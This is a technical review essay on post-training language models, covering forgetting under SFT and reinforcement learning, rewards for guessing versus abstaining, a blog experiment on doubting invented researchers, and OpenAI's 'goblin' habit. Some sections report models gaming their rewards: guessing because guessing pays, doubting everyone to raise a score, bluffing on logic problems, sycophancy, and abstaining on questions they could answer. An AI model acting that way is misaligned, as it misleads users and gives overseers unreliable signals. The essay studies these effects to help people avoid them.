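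When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the stored weights with a more careful test for rounding and still found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. So reinforcement learning does make smaller changes, but it doesn't confine them to a separate part of the network. This weakens Thinking Machines Lab's suggestion that its assistant lost instruction following easily because reinforcement learning had stored that ability in a small part of the network.

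### Exceptions to the law

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on each task, as the law predicts. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, SFT on answers from other sources produced about three times as much divergence as SFT on the model's own earlier answers (9.2 against 3.0) and slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0).

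*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiment on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal components behind old abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, makes a broader case against any single measure of drift. Three versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model had drifted almost equally far from the original but forgotten very different amounts:

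| Training | School mathematics | Drift | Average loss on two other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.0096 | −0.2 points |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 6.4 points |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 1.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 0.2 points |

Nie argues that forgetting depends on which partial answers the model trains on. SFT corrects the model after openings someone else wrote, while on-policy training corrects it after openings it wrote itself. This is plausible, but the experiment measures drift by comparing the words in the models' answers, not their probabilities. It therefore shows that this measure misses something important, but it doesn't directly contradict the KL law. The experiment is also very small, with one model and one new task.

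Mild SFT had the largest gain in this table and caused no forgetting. This result agrees with Joshi and colleagues, who argue that poor training settings cause much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. They revisited the worst case in *Retaining by Doing*, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially none of the model's other abilities.

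They also used the chemistry questions from *RL's Razor*, with a larger Qwen model. SFT raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered scores on other abilities by only 1.4. Choosing settings only for the highest chemistry score raised it by another 2.2 points but lowered the other scores by another 7.1. This is consistent with the original experiment, where most of the forgetting from SFT happened near its highest accuracy. A company that can accept slightly less than the best score may have little reason to choose reinforcement learning to reduce forgetting.

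Lower learning rates don't always help, though. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of SFT on reasoning examples lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. With one-fifth the learning rate, the score fell to 40.5% instead.

How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model by SFT. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the smaller Qwen model, which scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than the models trained by reinforcement learning. A teacher from the same family probably writes answers closer to the student's own, so this result fits the nearest-solution argument.

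### When reinforcement learning forgets too

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks too familiar to the models. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text, on five recent and less familiar tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. Its average score on 11 benchmarks of general ability fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

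Reinforcement learning still did better overall, but not on every test. On questions about real-world photographs, GRPO lowered the score by 20.7 points and SFT by 17.0. GRPO also lowered the model's navigation score from 20.8% before any training to 15.3%, even though navigation was one of the five tasks it trained on.

Adding a KL penalty didn't reliably help. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual penalty compares the old and new models only on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting happens on other prompts. They prove a limit on the loss for an old task:

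$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, D}.$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on the *old* task. The limit is very conservative for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require a divergence of at most 0.00002 per token.

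The idea is still useful, because a company can measure the divergence on ordinary chat prompts as well as on its own material. Thinking Machines Lab's repair step similarly used general chat to pull the assistant back towards the original model. By contrast, GRIN applies its unusually large KL coefficient to questions about the new documents, which doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive.

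### Why a private fact is different

None of these experiments taught a model arbitrary private facts. The models could already solve some of the mathematics, answer some of the chemistry questions or call some of the right tools, so reinforcement learning could build on those successes. Models also already follow many conventions some of the time. If a model uses the company's date format one time in eight, the nearest solution that is always correct is only 2.1 away on the scale used for the dates above.

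If the model gives "quarantine release log" a probability of 1 in 10,000, the nearest solution is 9.2 nats away (the same distance as the 13.3 bits above). On the measure the law uses, the distance at 99% accuracy is 4.6, about the same as SFT on the rare date format. More importantly, QRL has only one correct expansion, so reinforcement learning can't pick a closer solution than SFT and loses the main advantage described in *RL's Razor*.

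Even so, learning a fact may not do serious damage. In *Retaining by Doing*, training on general knowledge with GRPO moved one model by 4.1, and the model lost only 0.3 points elsewhere. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning than from SFT on such facts, but we can't use it to predict how much a model would forget under either method.

Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. As they moved the new target further from the model's starting point, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well. The simulation is only suggestive. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the target for reinforcement learning in the simulation was a mixture that included the old behaviour, while the target for SFT was only the new behaviour, which gave reinforcement learning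 an advantage from the start.

Someone has to write out such a fact anyway, so careful training settings and fresh answers may limit forgetting more than a later stage of reinforcement learning would.

### Lost abilities and unwanted habits

These studies measure lost abilities, not spillover. One result in *Retaining by Doing* shows why the two are hard to separate. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to general chat prompts beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, they never won, while after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, they won 42.0% of the time. The win rate doesn't show whether the SFT model lost its ability to chat or started answering every prompt as if it were a request for an equation.

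The KL law can't settle this either, because it measures divergence only on prompts from the new task. Two models might both write "03JUN2026" in batch reports, while only one also writes it in birthday messages. If the new-task prompts are all about batch reports, both models can have the same KL divergence. Detecting the format in birthday messages requires something like the specificity test from the pineapple experiment.

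## Invented answers and false denials after training

A model that has learned a company's glossary will also get questions about terms that aren't in it. Suppose someone at the drug company mistypes QRL as QDL. A model that has learned that QRL means "quarantine release log" might confidently answer "quarantine dispatch log", which doesn't exist. It could also make the opposite mistake and deny that QRL means anything. Training can cause both errors, and a test that covers only the terms in the glossary will miss the invented answers.

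### What learning new facts does to other answers

Researchers had suspected for years that SFT on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly under ten different prompts, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

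The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When training stopped at the best score on separate questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned so few of them. As it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples it had learned, as shares of the training set. Stopping early is good advice for someone who wants to teach a format, but it's no use to a company that wants the model to learn the new facts.

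Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar training examples were answered. In one multiple-choice experiment, the answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C, and the model then answered B or C on unfamiliar test questions. When the unfamiliar examples had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that answer. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were spread over the training set without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't. Training on a glossary that confidently expands every unfamiliar acronym may therefore teach the model to confidently expand any unfamiliar acronym.

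Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found another cause for the damage to old facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers. New facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If this holds for company material, random part numbers should be safer to teach than projects named after cities. Acronyms may fall somewhere in between, but the experiment didn't include any.

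In a separate test on real facts, ordinary SFT lowered the model's accuracy on facts it already knew by about 15 points. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. They call the method self-distillation, although the earlier copy gets no hint.

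This doesn't settle what the model would say about QDL. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model had known, while Kang and colleagues measured answers to questions it couldn't answer. A model might keep all its old facts and still invent an expansion. (Old beliefs can also come back after training, as they did for Hou and colleagues on COUNTER.)

### Why guessing costs nothing

In reinforcement learning, the grader determines whether guessing is rewarded. Suppose it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including wrong answers and "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ on average, so even a guess with a 1 in 10,000 chance is better than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most training and testing rewards guessing in this way. Following OpenAI's advice to make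 tasks guess-proof makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't reward the model for abstaining.

If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and abstaining still earns 0, answering pays only when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

*TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%.

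GRPO applies these rewards by comparing rollouts. Suppose a group of 16 contains four right answers, eight wrong ones and four that say "I don't know". Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Reward for right, wrong and "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, −1, 0 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The first reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, while the second encourages it. When Kang and colleagues gave their model a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 0, it abstained on those questions.

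### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding only correct answers affects how often a model abstains. They trained four models on competition mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned no reward. On word problems with no possible answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% of the time afterwards.

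The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, most of which lacked some necessary information, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The right share of unanswerable problems varied between models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% had almost no effect and 30% worked well. With 50%, Qwen2.5-7B became noticeably worse at solvable problems.

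The mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but all their answerable test questions were mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have done as well. Nobody can answer a problem with missing information, whereas a question about QRL has an answer that the model may or may not have learned.

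Workflows may have the same problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone made models more likely to invent a tool call when no suitable tool was available.

### Rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", as in the second row of the table above. On average across four sets of factual questions, this reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

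Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, got worse results with the same reward, which sometimes led to what they call an abstention trap, where the model starts to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores highest in them. Their own reward therefore gives "I don't know" −1 if any rollout in the group is right and 1 if none is. They also start with a stage that mixes in a reward for right answers only. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, in percent.

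| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, but it also reduced wrong answers because the model got better at recalling public facts. That benefit doesn't extend to terms the model has never seen. For glossaries, KARL's reward also has the drawback of counting a term as known if the model gets it right once in 16 tries. It then punishes the model for admitting doubt about an answer that is usually wrong.

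A penalty for errors can also make a model abstain from questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture with so many hard questions that answering every question would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering on a test of 500 easier questions fell from 100% to under 1%, although it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. This didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so abstention must have spread from the hard questions to the easier ones. A company that starts reinforcement learning before the model has learned most of its glossary could have the same problem.

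Changing the penalty for wrong answers may not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the change. If one rollout in 16 gives a wrong answer and the rest abstain, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, with a separate reward for accurate confidence. The company can choose a confidence threshold after training and hide answers below it. With this method, the small model's accuracy and calibration improved.

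Abstention, like a correct expansion, has to appear in some rollouts before a reward can reinforce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave two models a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions. One model abstained on every question, while the other abstained on 41% and its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% when abstaining was penalized. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed because the model rarely said "I don't know".

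SFT can supply the missing examples. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", their model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model that always answered.

### Teaching Qwen3-8B to doubt invented researchers

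A blog post by kalomaze, *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, describes a way to train Qwen3-8B to express doubt about made-up people while still answering questions about real ones. Before this training, the model usually answered detailed questions about a made-up researcher by inventing a career.

The reward came from a small scorer trained on pairs of good and bad answers. To get answers that expressed doubt, kalomaze began the model's reply with a note saying that the name was unfamiliar, and let the model continue. If the researcher was invented, the doubting answer was labelled good and the ordinary answer bad; for a famous researcher, the labels were reversed. kalomaze gave the scorer only the text that followed the note.

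The method depends on these opposite labels. If doubt had always been the good answer, the scorer could have rewarded a doubtful tone regardless of the person. Because the labels are reversed for real people, tone alone is right only half the time, so the score has to depend on whether the tone suits the person.

For each pair, training raised the score $s$ of the good answer above that of the bad one by minimising

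$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers inside Qwen at one token, and Qwen itself stayed frozen. Such a simple scorer can succeed only if Qwen already represents, in some form, whether an answer suits what it knows. It ranked every pair correctly, though kalomaze doesn't say whether these were new pairs. The average scores were:

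| Person | Confident answer | Doubtful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.08 | 0.36 |
| Invented | 0.50 | 1.88 |

There is some independent evidence that models keep this sort of knowledge even when they don't act on it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used rewards that taught a model to bluff on logic problems. After training, a linear readout of the model's internal state could still identify the true answer.

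A continuous score also helps when success is rare. If all 16 rollouts invent a career, the scorer may still rate a slightly hesitant one higher, and training can reinforce that hesitation. This works because doubt comes in degrees, unlike correctly stating what QRL stands for.

### How the first attempt went wrong

In the first attempt, the model increasingly denied knowing real people. The training questions contained unequal numbers of real and invented researchers, and the model tried to push its score as high as possible. The scores above show how an imbalance can do this. The post doesn't give the actual ratio, so the 80% here is only an illustration:

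| Behaviour | Average score, half invented | Average score, 80% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts everyone | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Believes in everyone | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Doubts only invented people | 1.98 | 1.92 |

If real and invented people appear in equal numbers, doubting everyone earns the least reward of the three strategies. But it earns most of the available reward when 80% of the people are invented, so learning to tell them apart adds much less.

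kalomaze made two corrections. The first balanced the two groups. The second rewarded the model for matching the spread of scores that the good examples had received, instead of for maximising its score. A model that maximises an unlimited score can keep exaggerating whatever raises that score, well beyond anything in the good examples. Under the new target, going further no longer earns more reward. After about 300 steps, the model expressed doubt about invented researchers and still answered questions about real ones. Because kalomaze made both corrections together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

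Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar overshoot in models that checked programs for bugs. When the reward for proving a program had a bug was too generous, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The new behaviour also carried over to another kind of question. In the post's one example, a user makes a false claim that is not about researchers. The original model agrees, while the trained model corrects the user but gets an unrelated detail wrong. This is encouraging but very thin evidence. The experiment is one author's work on one small model, with results mostly in graphs and no tests of other abilities.

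A more serious limitation is that the real researchers were all famous, since kalomaze chose them by their Wikipedia traffic. Real people the model has barely read about are harder. A company's terms are much more like those people than like Einstein, especially soon after training, so the method could still produce false denials of QRL.

### Grading a glossary of internal terms

A company that trains a model on its glossary should also ask about terms that aren't in it. At least four kinds of question are useful:

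| Question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| A term from the training glossary | The right expansion |
| A real internal term left out of training | "I don't know" |
| An invented term, such as QDL | "I don't know", or doubt that it exists |
| A public term that resembles an internal one | The public meaning |

Some unknown terms should appear in training and others only in the test. Otherwise the model could memorise which terms to reject. The invented terms should look like real ones, because a model that rejects "ZZXQ9" may still make up an expansion for "QDL".

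The grader should mark each row as right, wrong or an abstention. Suppose two models each expand 70 of 100 glossary terms correctly. The first invents expansions for the remaining 30, while the second invents 2 and answers "I don't know" to 28. They have the same accuracy, but the second is far safer to use. For made-up terms, "I don't know" should earn full marks. For glossary terms, it should score below the right expansion and above a wrong one, or the model can do well by answering "I don't know" to everything.

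A reasonable starting point is a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with roughly equal numbers of known and unknown terms. The company should track abstentions on glossary terms from the first few steps, because Che and colleagues' model stopped answering within ten. If the model can search the company's documents, the grader can also reward it for searching when a term is unfamiliar, so that it says "I don't know" only when the search finds nothing.

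## The goblin habit: a style reward that spread beyond its setting

In late 2025 ChatGPT began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations, a side effect that nobody had planned to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to a reward meant for a single optional setting, a personality called Nerdy. A company teaching a model its conventions might likewise reward its house style only under its own system prompt and expect the style to appear only there.

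### From complaints to a cause

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who kept running into "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

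With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, users and staff noticed many more creatures, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

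$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

A playful prompt alone could explain some of this. But the word also seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality prompts.

### Comparing rollouts with and without the word

The audit that found the cause is simple enough for a company to copy:

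1. Collect the rollouts from reinforcement learning, with their rewards.
2. For each task, separate the rollouts that contain the suspicious word from those that don't.
3. Compare the average reward of the two groups, separately for each reward signal.
4. Repeat this over many datasets and look for a signal that consistently favours the word.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help with the comparison. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

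That percentage would fit 16 datasets out of 21. If that was the count, and the datasets were independent, a reward that didn't favor goblins would reach at least 16 only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the reward was for outputs with goblins, but under GRPO even a tiny difference can matter, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a gap in reward, as it did with the penalty for wrong answers. If two of 16 rollouts mention a goblin and score 0.8, while the other 14 score 0.7, the goblin rollouts get an advantage of about +2.65. They would get the same advantage if they led by only 0.01. In practice rollouts also differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

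One weakness of the audit is that the rollouts differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To isolate the word's effect, a developer could replace "goblin" with a dull word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score both versions. If the grader favours the word itself, fixing the grader should be enough, but if it favours a tone that tends to come with goblins, the model may start mentioning some other creature instead.

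Counting words will also miss preferences that don't show up as words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden traits, such as a preference for one animal, can pass to a model through the judge's scores. In one test that paired elephants with tigers, overlap with the letters of the animals' names accounted for slightly less than half of what the model picked up.

Another option is to look for unwanted traits in the training data and adjust the reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that this worked when the data contained a clean signal for the trait. It worked poorly for general sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the signal was sparse. Increasing the adjustment only brought sycophancy back to roughly its level after SFT, and large adjustments lowered scores on general benchmarks.

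### Two routes out of the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked how often the two words appeared during training with and without it. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The same weights produce the answers in both settings, so some transfer isn't surprising. There is also a simple way to get equal proportions. Adding $\delta$ to a token's raw score multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta}$:

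$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If training adds the same $\delta$ to the logit of "goblin" for every prompt, the word becomes more common by about the same factor wherever it is rare. This is the simplest possible mechanism, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it was the actual one.

The second route is later training, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs as SFT examples. When some of those outputs mention goblins, the next round of SFT trains the model to imitate them, so its later outputs mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

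Recycling the model's outputs into SFT data can spread the habit further than reward alone, since SFT doesn't depend on the model writing "goblin" first. SFT examples can also be stored without the prompt that produced them, in which case a goblin-filled answer written under the Nerdy prompt would teach the model to mention goblins by default.

### What the figures leave open

The figures for released models don't fit an equal proportional rise. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* uses OpenAI's chart to report how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last column below converts each change into the $\delta$ that would produce it for a rare word.

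| Personality | Change in "goblin" | Multiplied by | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | less than 1 | negative |

The rise was largest in the personalities that sound most like Nerdy, and the rate fell in the two businesslike ones. If the habit had spread in equal proportion, every row would be near 40. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the training samples without the Nerdy prompt weren't typical of ordinary chats, or other training between the two models suppressed the word in some settings.

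The same figures suggest that the habit became concentrated in Nerdy fairly recently. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and most other responses came from the default personality, the gap under GPT-5.2 was only about threefold.

It's also unclear how much of the habit came from the Nerdy reward, because OpenAI reports no training run without it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would be well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started earlier. So the reward probably amplified a habit the model already had, and nobody has publicly explained where that original habit came from.

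The published figures also don't separate the two routes. The rise without the Nerdy prompt is good evidence of direct transfer during reinforcement learning, and the mentions of creatures in GPT-5.5's SFT data are good evidence that recycling could have added to it. OpenAI does not report the two training runs needed to measure each contribution, one with the reward but clean SFT data and one with the old SFT data but no reward.

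An outside test, *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, used a much smaller sample and reached a different conclusion. It collected ten answers from each of five models and found "goblin" in one answer from GPT-5, one from GPT-5.1 and none from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The author took this as evidence against blaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. But a word that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from a sample of ten about 60% of the time, so the test couldn't reliably detect a habit of that size.

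### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where most of the goblins appeared, in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it learned the habit too. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet OpenAI found that it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy.

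For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo noted that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. PC Gamer called it a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, since the model's weights still made the word "goblin" more likely. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, but only for models trained afterwards.

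OpenAI's published counts end with GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether those two repairs worked. If the filter removed every example that mentions a frog, it would also remove useful biology text, and a list of known creatures won't catch whatever habit the model picks up next.

### Experiments on where a trained habit travels

Zhao, Wu and colleagues recreated the habit under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always included the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt in front of every example. They then counted how often the model used the word under other system prompts. They repeated this with 15 training prompts and four behaviours, for a total of 120 models. These runs used SFT, so they resemble the recycling route more than the original reward.

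Their measure of confinement, which they call narrowness, is

$$\Delta = (\text{rate under the training prompt}) - (\text{average rate under the other prompts}),$$

leaving out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour. A value near zero means that the habit appears about equally often everywhere.

How far the goblin habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. It spread broadly when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly confined under some other prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how close each prompt keeps the model to its default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. To measure closeness, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and compared its average internal state with its average state with no system prompt. The further the prompt moved the model from its default, the more confined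 the habit was, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Correlation wouldn't show that closeness causes the spread, so they also changed closeness directly. In one experiment, they trained the model to say "Goblin" with no system prompt, then trained it again under a different prompt. Narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8, but this drop is less impressive than it sounds because a model that already says "Goblin" by default will naturally say it elsewhere.

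In a better test, the researchers first used ordinary web text, with no goblins, to train the model to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. When they taught it the new behaviours, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Matching the playful prompt to another persona instead reduced narrowness less for both behaviours. Closeness to the default therefore seems to cause wider spread, although the effect on goblins was modest.

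The playful prompt is the study's closest match to OpenAI's Nerdy personality, and without the extra first stage, "Goblin" stayed fairly well confined to it. But with a gap of 61.9 points, the word could still have appeared in up to 38% of answers elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' account would predict wider spread from Nerdy if ChatGPT treats it as a light variation on its default personality, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure.

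Reinforcement learning may also spread a behaviour by selecting among habits the model already has. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes using SFT to build a model that approximated a mixture of conditional policies, each specifying how to behave in different situations. Reinforcement learning then selected the policies that earned the most reward on the training questions. If this happens in ordinary models, a reward's effect outside its setting depends partly on which behaviours pretraining and SFT had already linked. For example, a model that associates playful mentors with goblins might carry both into other settings.

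### A house convention rewarded under one system prompt

Suppose the drug company rewards the model for opening every summary with "Bottom line:" and every batch report with the invented heading "QRL-7 status:", but only when the company's system prompt is present. Without that prompt, the model uses the first opening in 1 answer in 100 and the second in 1 in a million.

If training makes both "Bottom line:" and the batch heading ten times as common elsewhere, "Bottom line:" will open about 1 in 10 ordinary answers, and users will notice. The batch heading will appear in 1 in 100,000, which hardly matters. A proportional rise is a problem for words and formats already in general use. Most private conventions are safer in this respect because the model almost never produces them unprompted.

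Recycling removes this protection. Suppose the company later builds an SFT set with the system prompts stripped out. If 2.5% of the examples come from the batch-report assistant and 80% of those contain the heading, then the heading appears in 2% of the set. A model that matched its training data would use it in about 1 answer in 50, or 20,000 times as often as before. The subject of a request still distinguishes a batch report from a birthday message, so the heading would mostly appear in answers to requests that resemble the company's, but reports for other customers might well include it.

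The obvious precaution is to keep each system prompt attached to the answers it produced, or to leave those answers out of general training. The prompt's wording probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that conventions trained under "You are a helpful assistant" will spread further than those trained under a prompt that describes a very distinct role. Zhao and colleagues also confined behaviours during SFT with a KL penalty that preserves a reference persona.

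Training a behaviour with a special marker in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will appear only with that marker, either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to tie bad behaviour to a made-up "quarantine" token. The behaviour often came back when they replaced the token with ordinary English synonyms, or even when they negated the instruction containing it, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

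Training can also confine a behaviour too narrowly. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model trained with a fixed system prompt can learn a behaviour only for that prompt. If the drug company tests its conventions under the exact prompt it trained with, the model may score very well and then stop following them when an administrator rewrites the prompt. The company should test with reworded versions of its prompt, where the conventions should still appear, and with unrelated conversations, where they should be absent. The specificity test from the pineapple experiment covers the unrelated conversations.

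Few companies have ChatGPT's traffic, so most would find small changes hard to see. If a word starts at 1 answer in 10,000 and rises by 175%, it would appear on average 0.1 times in 1,000 test answers before training and about 0.3 times afterwards, which no one would notice. Looking at the model's token probabilities, or running the paired comparison on training rollouts, needs much less data.

### A harmless quirk or a warning

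The episode itself was mild. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless and even charming, and says the investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour. PC Gamer had doubts about the fix but considered the problem minor.

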